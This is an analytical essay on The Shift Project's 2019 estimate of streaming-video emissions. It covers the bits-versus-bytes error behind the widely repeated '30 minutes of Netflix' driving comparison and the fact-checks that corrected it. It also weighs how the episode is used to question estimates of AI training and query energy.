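# The Shift Project's 2019 streaming-video carbon estimate as a warning for AI energy claims

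## What The Shift Project said about online video in 2019

In July 2019 The Shift Project, a Paris think tank that works on the move away from fossil fuels, estimated that a year of online video viewing worldwide caused more than 300 million tonnes of emissions, roughly as much as Spain emits in a year. That October one of its staff told the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) that watching a half-hour show caused the same emissions as driving 3.9 miles. News sites went on repeating the driving comparison, many of them as a fact about Netflix, but it was wrong, and The Shift Project corrected it in June 2020. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, and others now cite the episode as a reason to distrust high estimates of how much electricity artificial intelligence (AI) uses.

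The 300 million tonnes is a total figure, an estimate for all use of a technology over a period. The half-hour figure is a unit figure, an estimate for one use, such as an hour of video or one chatbot query. The Shift Project used different methods for the two, rather than dividing the total by the number of uses to get the unit figure, so an error in one may not affect the other.

### Digital sobriety

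The Shift Project is a think tank whose members are large companies from various sectors. In April 2017 it asked Hugues Ferreboeuf to lead a working group on digital technology and energy, with support from two French public bodies, the Agence française de développement and the Caisse des Dépôts. In its final report, *Lean ICT* (2019), the group warned that digital technology could raise energy use on balance. Its main reason was the rebound effect, in which people use a service more as it becomes more efficient, cancelling some or all of the energy saved. The think tank has continued to work on the subject, and its *AI, data, and computing* (2025) deals with how to fit digital infrastructure into a decarbonised world.

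Maxime Efoui-Hess, an engineer trained in climate science and computer modelling, led the follow-up report on video. *Climate crisis* (Efoui-Hess, 2019) started from the group's finding that digital technology caused close to 4% of the world's carbon emissions, more than civil aviation, and that its impact was growing by 8% a year. The report used video as a practical case for "digital sobriety", which means choosing which digital uses deserve limited resources, so that society stays within physical limits and keeps the uses it values most. Video was the obvious candidate because it made up about 80% of internet traffic, and ten hours of high-definition film hold more data than all the articles in the English Wikipedia.

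Efoui-Hess devoted most of the report to subjects other than carbon accounting, including cheaper subscriptions with a data cap, rules against autoplay and other designs that keep people watching, and whether such rules could coexist with net neutrality (the principle that network operators treat all content alike). He wanted a public debate about which kinds of video matter. The emissions calculation takes up two pages and part of an annex. In *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming* (2025), the media scholar Judith Keilbach found that news coverage concentrated on the emission figures and ignored the recommendations.

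### From gigabytes to tonnes

The calculation uses the following terms. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the electricity a 1,000-watt appliance uses in one hour. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. An emission factor is the CO2e released per kWh of electricity generated, and it depends on the share generated from fossil fuels. Energy intensity is the electricity used per unit of service, such as kWh per gigabyte (kWh/GB) or per hour of viewing. Bitrate is the amount of data sent per second of video, usually in megabits per second (Mbps). Eight bits make one byte, so an 8 Mbps stream delivers one megabyte per second.

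With these terms the method fits on two lines:

electricity = (data × energy intensity) + (viewing time × device power)

emissions = electricity × emission factor

Efoui-Hess took the world's total internet traffic from Cisco and each video service's share of it from Sandvine, both network equipment companies. He counted only video that people stream on demand from a server, which excludes things like remote surveillance cameras. This video made up nearly 60% of world traffic, and he divided it into films and series (Netflix, Amazon Prime and similar services), YouTube and similar sites, pornography, and a remainder that includes social networks. Sandvine had no category for pornography, so he used an audience-measurement tool to count visits to the 100 most popular sites and multiplied them by the average data per visit on Pornhub, assuming the other sites were technically similar.

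He then had to estimate viewing time, because the electricity a phone or laptop uses depends on how long it runs rather than how much data it receives. He converted the volume of data into hours watched by assuming an average bitrate of 3 Mbps for all online video.

Efoui-Hess converted data and hours to electricity using the "1byte" model, which the *Lean ICT* group had built. For data centres, the model divides the electricity they all use by the data they transfer. It does the same for wired, WiFi and mobile networks separately, and Efoui-Hess averaged those three results. Coroama and Hilty (2014), in *Assessing Internet Energy Intensity*, call this kind of estimate top-down. It gives each gigabyte an equal share of all the electricity, including what equipment draws whether or not anyone is watching. This is a reasonable way to divide up a total, but Coroama and Hilty found that estimates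 of energy intensity, the electricity used per gigabyte, varied by a factor of more than 20,000. Those estimates, published over about a decade and made by various methods, ranged from 0.0064 to 136 kWh/GB.

The values in the 1byte model are well inside that range. George Kamiya, an analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), gave its network values as 0.15 to 0.88 kWh/GB in the IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020). A code version by the programmer ChrisButterworth (2022) uses the same minimum and maximum, a middle value of 0.43 kWh/GB, and 0.072 kWh/GB for data centres. On those numbers, an average gigabyte of video uses about 0.56 kWh before it reaches the screen.

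Finally, Efoui-Hess applied a world average emission factor of 0.519 kg of CO2e per kWh, which gives an average of about 0.29 kg of CO2e per gigabyte.

The estimate for all the traffic was more than 300 million tonnes of CO2e for 2018. Dividing by the emission factor gives nearly 580 billion kWh of electricity. Efoui-Hess compared the total with Spain's emissions, using a 2010 value of 311.6 million tonnes. He compared emissions from on-demand films and series with those of Chile's whole economy, and emissions from pornography with those of French homes. The Shift Project's web page for the report, *Climate crisis* (2019), also gives the total as 1% of global emissions and a fifth of those from digital technology.

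Efoui-Hess also found that the devices people watch on add little to the total. According to *Lean ICT*, an hour of use takes about 0.02 kWh on a laptop and less than 0.01 kWh on a smartphone, compared with 0.56 kWh for every gigabyte of data. Efoui-Hess and Geist (2020), in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, later put the devices' share of the total at about 1%. The share is small partly because his average covers phones and laptops but not televisions, and excludes the energy needed to manufacture any of them. With those choices, the total depends almost entirely on the volume of data and the energy intensity of data centres and networks. The assumed bitrate affects only the hours of device use, so it barely changes the 300 million tonnes.

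### The interview

In the autumn, an AFP journalist asked The Shift Project how much energy 30 minutes of online video uses. According to Efoui-Hess and Geist, a staff member worked out the half-hour figure "mentally in a snap" during the interview, from the spreadsheet in front of him, and nobody checked it.

In the report, Efoui-Hess started from a known volume of data and used the bitrate only to estimate viewing time. To answer the journalist, the staff member had to do the reverse, starting from viewing time and using the bitrate to estimate the data. Data centres and networks account for nearly all the electricity in this calculation, and their estimated use rises in proportion to the bitrate, so doubling the bitrate nearly doubles the answer.

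AFP published the result on 28 October 2019 in *Chill your Netflix habit, climate experts say* (Donovan, 2019). Donovan wrote that, according to Efoui-Hess, a half-hour show would lead to emissions of 1.6 kg of CO2e, equivalent to driving 3.9 miles (6.28 km). Her next paragraph gave the comparison with Spain. A reader would naturally assume that both findings came from the same study.

The half-hour figure does not appear in the July 2019 report. Efoui-Hess and Geist wrote in 2020 that none of The Shift Project's reports included it, and that the model was meant for estimating worldwide totals and was unsuited to single acts of viewing.

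That defence is not entirely convincing, because The Shift Project had published unit figures before. *Lean ICT* used the same 1byte model to estimate that streaming ten minutes of high-definition video takes as much electricity as running a 2,000-watt oven for five minutes, though the working group warned that such comparisons were only orders of magnitude. The oven comparison works out at about 0.5 kWh for half an hour of video, or 0.26 kg of CO2e at the world emission factor, around a sixth of what AFP printed. The think tank had also released a browser add-on, Carbonalyser, to go with the video report. Donovan described it as showing users the electricity use and CO2 emissions from their browsing, and how far they would have to drive to match the emissions. So a journalist who asked for the footprint of one show wanted the sort of figure The Shift Project already offered the public.

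### From "a half-hour show" to "30 minutes of Netflix"

The AFP story mentions Netflix in the headline, in a photo caption about subscriber growth, and in other paragraphs about the streaming business, but not in the sentence that gives the number. Efoui-Hess and Geist explained that the staff member had meant an average for all online video, and that The Shift Project avoided figures for single companies, partly because few of them disclosed enough data.

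Some outlets ran the agency's text nearly unchanged, as Courthouse News did in *Chill Your Netflix Habit, Climate Experts Say*. Others adjusted it. The New York Post's version, which the blog Skeptical Science quotes, describes watching a half-hour show "via an on-demand video app" and credits the estimate to "researchers". Shows on such apps are already a narrower category than online video, which also includes YouTube clips and videos on social networks.

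Two days after the AFP story, Paul Ratner wrote it up for the website Big Think. The summary at the top of the Amazing Stories reprint, *Your Netflix binge-watching makes climate change worse, say experts* (2019), equates "a half hour of Netflix" with driving almost four miles, though the body of the article still has "a half-hour show". The next day, The Logical Indian published *Half-Hour Of 'Netflix & Chill' Leads To Emission Of CO2* (2019), with the same mismatch between headline and text. Terrapass cites Ratner's article as the first reference in *Does Binge Watching Leave a Carbon Footprint?*, where it advises worried viewers to consider buying carbon offsets.

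By January 2020, even critics knew the claim as one about Netflix. *Go ahead and watch a movie on Netflix!* (2020), a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, disputes the number but presents it as what news outlets had reported about half an hour of Netflix.

The claim began as a quick calculation in an interview, but later articles changed its wording and attributed it to published research. Vice's *Binging Less Netflix Isn’t Going to Stop Climate Change* describes the show as an episode of *The Office* and attributes the claim to a 2018 report that Big Think had recirculated. Krosofsky (2021), in *Are Netflix and Other Streaming Services Bad for the Environment?*, wrote that a study by Efoui-Hess had "concluded" it, and cited the New York Post. *Streaming’s Environmental Footprint Is Not What It May Seem*, from the Beeck Center, a research centre at Georgetown University,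 refers to an hour-long show and almost eight miles, and attributes the claim to the July 2019 study.

Kamiya made the same attribution in his IEA commentary, the fact-check that did most to correct the number. He wrote that the figures "come from a July 2019 report by the Shift Project", which is true of the 300 million tonnes but not of the 1.6 kg. He also listed seven outlets that had repeated the Netflix claim, including Gizmodo and the German broadcaster DW. The Gizmodo and DW articles he had in mind cannot have repeated it, because both date from July 2019, three months before the AFP interview. Gizmodo's *Your Binge-Watching of Netflix and Porn Is Contributing to Millions of Tons* and DW's *Is Netflix bad for the environment?* (2019) give the worldwide total with no half-hour figure. Efoui-Hess and Geist also named Gizmodo and DW among the outlets that had spread the 1.6 kg figure,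 in the reply that explained where it came from.

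## Why the half-hour figure was wrong, and what stayed in dispute

The half-hour figure was wrong mainly because The Shift Project's spreadsheet had a bitrate in the wrong unit. Efoui-Hess assumed that online video averages 3 megabits per second, but the spreadsheet used 3 megabytes per second, which is eight times as much data.

At 3 megabytes per second, an hour of streaming transfers 10.8 GB. Data centres and networks need about 6.05 kWh to deliver that at 0.56 kWh per gigabyte, and the phone or laptop adds roughly 0.015 kWh, for a total of 6.1 kWh. At 0.519 kg of CO2e per kWh, that produces 3.2 kg for an hour and 1.6 kg for half an hour, the figure AFP printed.

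With the right unit, an hour of video is about 1.4 GB, and streaming it uses 0.77 kWh and emits 0.4 kg of CO2. Half an hour emits 0.2 kg, equivalent to driving about 1 km rather than more than 6 km.

According to Efoui-Hess and Geist, the think tank made the mistake when it built the spreadsheet for the video report, months before the interview. The team's sensitivity tests, which change each assumption in turn to see how much the result changes, missed the error because the bitrate barely affects the worldwide total. The team might have noticed it from the oven comparison in *Lean ICT*, which came to about a sixth of the staff member's answer.

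### The checks by Koomey and Kamiya

The BBC asked Jonathan Koomey to look into the claim and broadcast an interview with him on 24 January 2020. In *Go ahead and watch a movie on Netflix!* he put half an hour of Netflix at under 20 g of CO2, "probably much less", but did not show his calculation. By that estimate, the half-hour figure was at least 80 times too high.

Kamiya published his calculations a month later in Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2020), which the IEA republished. He noticed that the claim implied a bitrate of 24 Mbps, although The Shift Project had stated 3 Mbps, and suggested that somebody had confused bits with bytes. He estimated that Netflix used 0.12 to 0.24 kWh per hour, which would emit 28 to 57 g of CO2 per half hour, or about as much as driving 200 metres.

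Kamiya also applied the claim to all of Netflix's viewing. Customers watched at least 165 million hours a day, so at 6.1 kWh an hour they would have used about 370 terawatt-hours a year (one terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kWh). That is more than the United Kingdom's annual electricity demand, which rules the figure out regardless of how much electricity networks or televisions use. His other comparison, with the 0.45 TWh that Netflix reported for 2019, is weaker because Netflix's number leaves out viewers' televisions and broadband. Even his own later estimate, multiplied by the same viewing hours, comes to about 4.6 TWh, some ten times what Netflix reported.

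At the end of 2020 Kamiya cut his central estimate from 82 g per hour to 36 g, based on electricity use of 0.077 kWh. By that estimate, half an hour of Netflix emitted 18 g, the same as driving 100 metres, and The Shift Project's half-hour figure was about 90 times too high. The table breaks down an hour of video into its parts.

| One hour of video | Half-hour figure, doubled | With the unit corrected | Kamiya, December 2020 |
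|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10.8 GB | 1.35 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Data centres | 0.78 kWh | 0.10 kWh | 0.004 kWh |
| Networks | 5.27 kWh | 0.66 kWh | 0.018 kWh |
| Devices | 0.015 kWh | 0.015 kWh | 0.055 kWh |
| All electricity | 6.1 kWh | 0.77 kWh | 0.077 kWh |
| CO2e | 3.2 kg | 0.4 kg | 0.036 kg |

In the updated IEA commentary, Kamiya found The Shift Project's energy intensity about 35 times too high for data centres and 50 times too high for networks. These multiples are larger than the gaps in the table because they compare equal amounts of data, whereas the corrected hour in the table carries less data than Kamiya's. The Shift Project had also put the electricity use of viewing devices about 4 times too low. It had assumed that people watch half their video on phones and half on laptops, but 70% of Netflix viewing is on televisions. Viewing devices account for 72% of the electricity in Kamiya's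 estimate and less than 2% in The Shift Project's.

### How much the unit error explains

The Shift Project replied to the February version of Kamiya's article in June 2020. Efoui-Hess and Geist called the half-hour figure "undeniably wrong" and said the unit error accounted for about 90% of the gap between it and Kamiya's estimate. They added that the same error changed their published total by only 1%.

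The half-hour figure was about 1.5 kg above Kamiya's range, and correcting the unit removes 1.4 kg of that gap, or about 90%. That percentage shows very little, because dividing any number by eight removes 87.5% of it. The unit error would therefore have explained at least 87.5% of the gap even if the true footprint of a half-hour show were almost nothing.

Errors in this calculation multiply, so it makes more sense to compare them as ratios. The half-hour figure was 28 to 57 times Kamiya's February estimate. The unit error explains a factor of 8, which leaves a factor of 4 to 7. Against his December estimate, the remaining factor is about 10, so The Shift Project's other assumptions inflated the figure slightly more than the unit error did.

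Efoui-Hess and Geist traced nearly all of the gap that remained in June to the electricity that networks use per gigabyte. They had assumed 0.488 kWh/GB, while Kamiya had assumed 0.058. When they put his value into their own model, the result fell within his range.

Efoui-Hess and Geist defended their value of 0.4 kg per hour by pointing out that it is close to the 0.36 kg that Shehabi and colleagues calculated in 2014 for streaming in the United States. But that study described 2011, and Kamiya cited research in which the energy intensity of networks had halved every two years since 2000. The Shift Project assumed efficiency gains of 10 to 15% a year, which would halve energy intensity in five to seven years. Efoui-Hess and Geist granted that the comparison needed caution, but noted that video files had grown a lot since 2011.

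The Shift Project also argued that Kamiya's results were themselves uncertain by a factor of up to 32, because his scenarios ran from 0.037 to 1.199 kWh per hour. But those scenarios describe different ways of watching. The low one is a standard-definition video on a phone over WiFi, and the high one is an ultra-high-definition video over a 4G mobile network. Their energy use should differ, and that difference doesn't make the average uncertain by a factor of 32.

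### The 300 million tonnes

The unit error barely changed the total. It overstated the bitrate and so understated viewing time, which if anything made the total about 1% too low. But the total and the corrected half-hour figure both use the same 0.56 kWh per gigabyte, so Kamiya's other criticisms apply to both.

The 300 million tonnes corresponds to about 580 TWh of electricity. Kamiya's IEA commentary gives about 200 TWh for all the world's data centres and 250 TWh for all its networks. On those figures, online video used more electricity than all data centres and networks combined, even though they also handle much besides video.

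The total is possible on The Shift Project's own figures. Efoui-Hess and Geist gave about 500 TWh for data centres and 478 TWh for networks. Video made up about 60% of traffic, and 60% of the two energy figures combined is 587 TWh.

The split between the two parts fits less well. The 1byte model puts about 87% of each gigabyte's electricity in the networks. For video, that comes to about 500 TWh, more than the 478 TWh The Shift Project gave for all network traffic in 2017. This is probably because Efoui-Hess averaged wired, WiFi and mobile networks as if each carried a third of the video, and mobile networks use far more electricity per gigabyte. Dividing The Shift Project's network electricity by its own traffic estimate gives about 0.34 kWh/GB instead of 0.488. With the lower value, the estimate of 300 million tonnes would fall by about a quarter.

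Much of the remaining disagreement concerns data centres. The IEA estimated that they used 198 TWh worldwide in 2018. The French group GreenIT put the figure at about 300 TWh, the Borderstep Institute in Berlin at about 400, and The Shift Project at about 500. Greenpeace East Asia, working from measurements in China, estimated 160 TWh for Chinese data centres alone. If both this estimate and the IEA's were right, data centres in the rest of the world would have used only 38 TWh. Efoui-Hess and Geist concluded that the IEA's figure was probably too low, though the estimate for China could equally be too high.

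By a rough recalculation, the two sides were closer on total emissions than on the half-hour figure. If video accounted for 60% of the IEA's 450 TWh, it used 270 TWh, which is about 140 million tonnes at The Shift Project's emission factor. That is a little under half of The Shift Project's estimate, whereas its corrected half-hour figure is about ten times Kamiya's. The recalculation leaves out televisions, which would raise the total.

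In March 2021, The Shift Project revised its model of the whole digital sector. Ferreboeuf, Efoui-Hess and Verne (2021), in *Environmental impacts of digital technology*, put the sector's emissions at 1.84 billion tonnes in 2019, or 3.5% of the world's, compared with about 2.1 billion in the 2018 work. They used more sources and put very large data centres, which are more efficient, in a separate category. They estimated that energy use was growing by 6.2% a year, where Efoui-Hess and Geist had quoted 9%. Even after these modest changes, The Shift Project's estimate of the sector's share of emissions was far above Kamiya's, which was around 1.5%. Ferreboeuf and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had produced a global figure from measurements, so every estimate was an extrapolation or a model.

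### Average and marginal attribution

Part of the dispute is about how to divide up the energy used by shared equipment, which better measurements would not settle. Average attribution gives each use an equal share of the total, while marginal attribution counts only the extra energy that the use causes. In *Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021), the Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy in London, explains the difference using a bus network. Dividing a year's fuel by a year's passenger-kilometres gives the average fuel per passenger-kilometre, but one more passenger hardly changes how much fuel the buses burn.

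Home internet equipment uses much the same power whether or not anyone is streaming. Malmodin (2023), in *Just measure IT!*, metered the electronics in one Swedish household. The modem and router drew a nearly constant load of about 12.7 watts, and normal use, including streaming, added 0.1 to 0.2 watts. Downloading by cable at over 400 Mbps, roughly a hundred times the rate of a Netflix stream, added 0.3 watts, though the same download over WiFi added 2.5 to 5.5 watts.

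One household is weak evidence, and Malmodin works for Ericsson, which sells network equipment. But network operators saw the same pattern during the pandemic. The Carbon Trust cites Telefónica, whose data traffic rose by 45% in 2020 while its energy use fell slightly.

In 2020 Malmodin proposed a "power model" that assigns network electricity mostly by time. Each user is assigned a fixed number of watts while online, plus an amount that depends on their data rate. For the core of a fixed network, the Carbon Trust gives 1.5 watts plus 0.03 watts per Mbps, so doubling the rate of a 4 Mbps stream adds only 0.12 watts there. For the 4G access network, the figure is 1 watt plus 1.5 watts per Mbps, so the same doubling raises the power from 7 watts to 13. The finding that time matters more than data therefore holds much better for home broadband than for a phone on 4G.

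In February, Kamiya found The Shift Project's network intensity 6 to 17 times too high. In his December update, he switched to Malmodin's time-based values and found it about 50 times too high. The rise in his overall figure from "28 to 57 times" to "90 times" therefore partly reflects a new way of allocating network electricity, which could not have been in wide use in 2019 because Malmodin had not yet published it.

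The case against using kWh per gigabyte has since grown stronger. Mytton, Lundén and Malmodin (2024), in *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume*, argued that the relationship between data and network energy is nonlinear. Ericsson estimates that data traffic grew about 80-fold between 2007 and 2023, while the electricity used by information and communication technology grew only 1.4-fold. Part of the gap is due to idle power, which doesn't vary with traffic, and part to newer equipment that handles more data per kWh.

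Marginal attribution has problems too. If every user counts only the extra watts, nobody accounts for the power the router draws even when idle, and the amounts assigned to each use add up to less than the total. The method also assumes that the equipment stays the same. Operators build networks to handle the busiest hours, so they may have to install more equipment if enough people move to higher resolutions. The Carbon Trust acknowledges that neither of its two methods captures this. *Energy consumption of data transfer* modelled several kinds of internet use and found that higher-resolution video raised total energy use even as the energy per gigabyte fell.

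Someone who wants to know what skipping tonight's film would change needs a marginal estimate. Average attribution suits a yearly total, which has to include idle power, but it is much less suitable for estimating the effect of one person watching half an hour of video.

### Industry money and company data

The Carbon Trust used average attribution for its main result, which was 55 g of CO2e per hour of streaming in Europe in 2020. Its electricity estimate was 0.188 kWh, nearly two and a half times Kamiya's. Its emissions figure is closer to Kamiya's 36 g only because European electricity is cleaner than the world average. The Shift Project's corrected 0.77 kWh is about four times the Carbon Trust's electricity estimate and ten times Kamiya's.

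Estimates of the electricity a home router uses for streaming depend heavily on the method. The Carbon Trust assigned 71 watt-hours of router electricity to each hour of streaming. The modem and router that Malmodin metered would take more than five hours to use that much. The Carbon Trust's figure is higher because average attribution includes the electricity the router uses when it is on but nobody is using it, and spreads that electricity over the data that passes through.

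Netflix provided seed funding for the study through DIMPACT, a group of media companies that works with the University of Bristol, and the study's methods came from models that DIMPACT and Netflix had developed. The Carbon Trust had full editorial control. It consulted Kamiya, Koomey and Malmodin, among others, so the lower estimates are not fully independent of one another. According to Ofcom's *Carbon emissions of streaming and digital terrestrial television*, the study anonymised the participating companies' results, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

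Keilbach objects that companies control much of the data and that those who pay for a study can benefit from its scope, though she does not suggest that any of these calculations is incorrect. The Carbon Trust counted only the electricity that devices use, while another 2021 study, by the consultancy Carnstone, attributed 80% of a viewing device's emissions to making, transporting and installing it. She also found Netflix's environmental reports opaque. They mixed accounting methods in one table, and the 5% or less of its footprint that Netflix assigned to streaming covered only data centres.

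Industry funding doesn't make 0.188 kWh wrong, and anyone with a plug-in meter can repeat Malmodin's router test. Network energy is harder to verify because, as the Carbon Trust itself says, few public data points exist for it. The Shift Project and Kamiya also disagreed most about this number.

The media scholar Laura Marks took The Shift Project's side in Simon Fraser University's *Why did the International Energy Association attack The Shift Project?* She objected that Kamiya had tested a claim about all online video against Netflix, which is unusually efficient because it keeps copies of its films on servers near its viewers. Her criticism is fair, although news outlets had turned the claim into one about Netflix. She also thought the IEA's data-centre figure was very low, but conceded that Kamiya had "some justification" for criticising the model. The unit error was in the spreadsheet,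 and the 1.6 kg Kamiya criticised was the number AFP had published, so Marks was wrong to describe the error as a verbal slip that he had then applied to all of The Shift Project's calculations.

Marks and her colleagues had published their own estimate in 2020, putting the emissions from 35 hours of high-definition video at 2.68 tonnes of CO2, or 77 kg per hour. Kamiya noted in his IEA update that this was more than 2,100 times his figure. People watch over a billion hours of YouTube a day, so at 77 kg per hour YouTube alone would emit about 28 billion tonnes a year, more than 90 times The Shift Project's total for all online video.

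## How the episode is used against estimates of AI's energy per task

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation made the fullest case for treating the streaming episode as a warning about AI energy estimates, in *Rethinking Concerns About AI's Energy Use* (2024). The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. Castro argues that people have repeatedly overestimated the energy use of digital technology, that some early AI estimates have "fallen into the same trap", and that policymakers should therefore be careful not to overreact to them.

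Castro's history starts with a 1999 *Forbes* article, which predicted that the internet economy would use half of the electric grid's output within a decade, and then turns to the half-hour figure. The *Forbes* article forecast total demand, while the half-hour figure described one use of an existing service, so the two are not examples of the same mistake. Castro also writes that The Shift Project "eventually corrected" its estimate, but it corrected only the unit error, and Efoui-Hess and Geist described the results in its reports as uncontested.

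Castro's recommendations are milder than the history he recounts might suggest. He wants US agencies to develop a standard way to measure the energy AI models use, and the White House to ask the leading companies to publish their figures. He also wants regulators to consider that rules against bias or harmful output can raise energy use, and he wants governments to use AI to cut their own emissions. People who think AI's footprint is larger than companies admit also want more disclosure. The dispute is mainly about whether the early AI estimates failed as the streaming estimate did.

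### The "five cars" estimate

Castro's main example is an estimate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum calculated the emissions from training several language models. They ran the models on their own chips, measured the power drawn, and multiplied it by the training times that developers had reported.

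The famous estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a good one. Google had used such a search to improve a translation model and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed each step used as much energy as a step in training a full-sized model on eight graphics chips (GPUs). That came to about 656,000 kWh and 284 tonnes of CO2e, roughly the lifetime emissions of five cars, including their fuel.

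Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), a mostly Google team that included the search's developers, put the real emissions at 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They explained that the search had used a smaller model as a stand-in for the full task. Its smaller size reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and it also processed an eighth as much data per step. Correcting for both reduces the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes.

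The remaining factor of about five comes from where the search ran. Strubell and colleagues had modelled GPUs in an average US data centre. Google used its own chips, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of electricity, in a building that needed less power for cooling and other overheads. So the "88 times" that Castro quotes combines a mistake about the search with a difference between Google and the average organisation. Patterson and colleagues separate the two, and say the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation.

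This resembles the streaming case. Wrong inputs multiplied the estimate, and assuming average efficiency for an unusually efficient company raised it further. The published numbers also contained a warning sign, as the oven comparison in *Lean ICT* did. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that the search would take 32,623 hours on Google's chips, almost exactly the time Google later reported. They gave no emissions for that version because Google had not published the chips' power draw. At the 208 watts Google later measured, emissions would have been less than 5 tonnes, even with their assumptions about cooling and the grid. They did publish the cost of renting the computers, which was more than 20 times lower on Google's chips than on GPUs.

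The errors had different causes, though. The Shift Project made its mistake in its own spreadsheet and could have found it there. Strubell and colleagues were reconstructing a Google experiment, and Patterson and colleagues agreed that the details they needed were scattered through several subsections of Google's paper. Strubell also made suggestions for the Patterson paper, which corrected her estimate. The method worked where developers had reported more, and Castro uses the Strubell team's estimate for another model, BERT, in his own table of training emissions.

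The claim then spread much as the half-hour figure did. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that news outlets picked up the "five cars" estimate after one of the researchers behind it posted it in a table on Twitter. Many outlets presented it as the emissions from training an AI model in general, although the study that produced the estimate also put one model at just 26 pounds of CO2e. The table encouraged this misreading by listing the search under the heading "Training one model".

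AI developers later trained models so large that their emissions passed the mistaken estimate of 284 tonnes, which had been 88 times too high for Google's neural architecture search in 2018. Nothing similar happened in streaming. Castro's own table has three such models: the largest Llama 2 model at 291 tonnes, Gopher at 380 and GPT-3 at 552. Luccioni and colleagues cite Google's figure of 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models and Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for its 2024 Llama 3 models, about 40 times the mistaken estimate.

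Castro criticises a *Guardian* columnist who, in December 2023, attributed a carbon footprint of about 300 tonnes to an early model such as GPT-2 and reasoned that bigger models must have bigger footprints. The figure was far too high for GPT-2, which Castro puts at about 0.7 tonnes. But several larger models had already reached 300 tonnes, so it would also have been a mistake to dismiss the worry because the figure was wrong.

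A less quoted finding from 2019 has also held up. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs behind one of their own models and estimated that these experiments emitted about 2,000 times as much as training the model once. The ratio is smaller at AI companies, but *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the computing used for development at each of three companies.

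### Ten times a web search

The best-known estimate for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) is that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.003 kWh, ten times as much as a web search. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Hennessy was talking about cost rather than energy, and he had no connection with ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. In October 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries published an estimate that combined Hennessy's remark with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison.

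Like the half-hour figure, the 3 Wh estimate began with a remark in an interview, but it was a rough guess from weak data rather than a unit error. Better data have since replaced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that an average query used 0.34 Wh. In August Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, includes five for ordinary production chatbots that lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. So 3 Wh is about ten times too high for a short answer from a 2025 chatbot.

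It is harder to say that de Vries's estimate of 3 Wh was too high in 2023. Google also reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, when it was 0.24 Wh. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than double de Vries's estimate. Gemini is not ChatGPT, and the kinds of prompts people sent may have changed, so this doesn't prove him right, but the 2025 figures can't show that he was wrong at the time. He may have made a fair estimate that journalists kept using for too long.

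Some errors were also underestimates. Castro gives 0.047 kWh per thousand queries for text generation, or 0.047 Wh each. Bahi lists the same measurement as covering outputs of ten tokens (words or parts of words), whereas a short chatbot answer runs to several hundred. Anyone who used Castro's number for a chatbot query would have had an estimate about one-seventh of Altman's figure.

The AI claim that most resembles the half-hour figure is The Washington Post's 2024 claim that writing a 100-word email with ChatGPT takes 0.14 kWh, about 400 times Altman's average. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (2025), a blogger who writes as hauntsaninja and has worked at OpenAI since 2020 checked the claim against the company's prices. At $10 per million tokens, OpenAI charged roughly a tenth of a cent for an email of about 120 tokens, but the electricity alone would have cost 0.7 cents even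 at a cheap 5 cents per kWh. This is the same kind of check as Kamiya's multiplication of the half-hour figure by all of Netflix's viewing, and it supports Castro's view that some AI estimates were wildly inflated.

The newer, lower figures also have limits. Altman gave no method and did not say what he had counted. Google explained its method and included idle machines and cooling, but it reported a median, which gives little information about the most demanding prompts. Both figures come from companies with an interest in a low number, and Google's figure and most of those in Bahi's database exclude training. Ostrovsky includes a share of the energy used to develop the model and estimates about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which is still a fifth of the old estimate. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its energy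 use by 1%.

### Seconds of Netflix

Michael Coren, the climate advice columnist at The Washington Post, drew on the streaming precedent in August 2025, in the newsletter that introduced his column. He recalled the "panic" over Netflix and asked whether AI consumed as much as people feared. With Planet FWD, a company that analyses emissions, he concluded that individuals' chatbot questions were not the problem. He did not extend that conclusion to AI as a whole. He was much more concerned about its spread into customer service, workplace management and warfare, and warned that companies could use up the efficiency gains by building bigger models powered by fossil fuels.

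In the same newsletter he wrote that a ChatGPT question "reportedly" uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. The Post repeated this in October in the description of a podcast with Coren, *Talking to ChatGPT drains energy. These other things are worse* (2025). By then, both Altman and Google had given figures about a tenth as high. He also used old streaming numbers, writing that Kamiya had found Netflix's emissions to be 25 to 53 times lower than the claim, which fits Kamiya's first calculation rather than the updated one.

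The programmer Simon Willison (2025) divided Altman's 0.34 Wh per prompt by Kamiya's early range of 120 to 240 Wh for an hour of Netflix, and found that a prompt uses as much electricity as 5 to 10 seconds of viewing. The updated figure in the IEA commentary, 77 Wh per hour, gives about 16 seconds. That is still a small amount, but a lower figure for streaming makes a prompt look larger by comparison. Willison added that AI's footprint also includes training and the construction of data centres.

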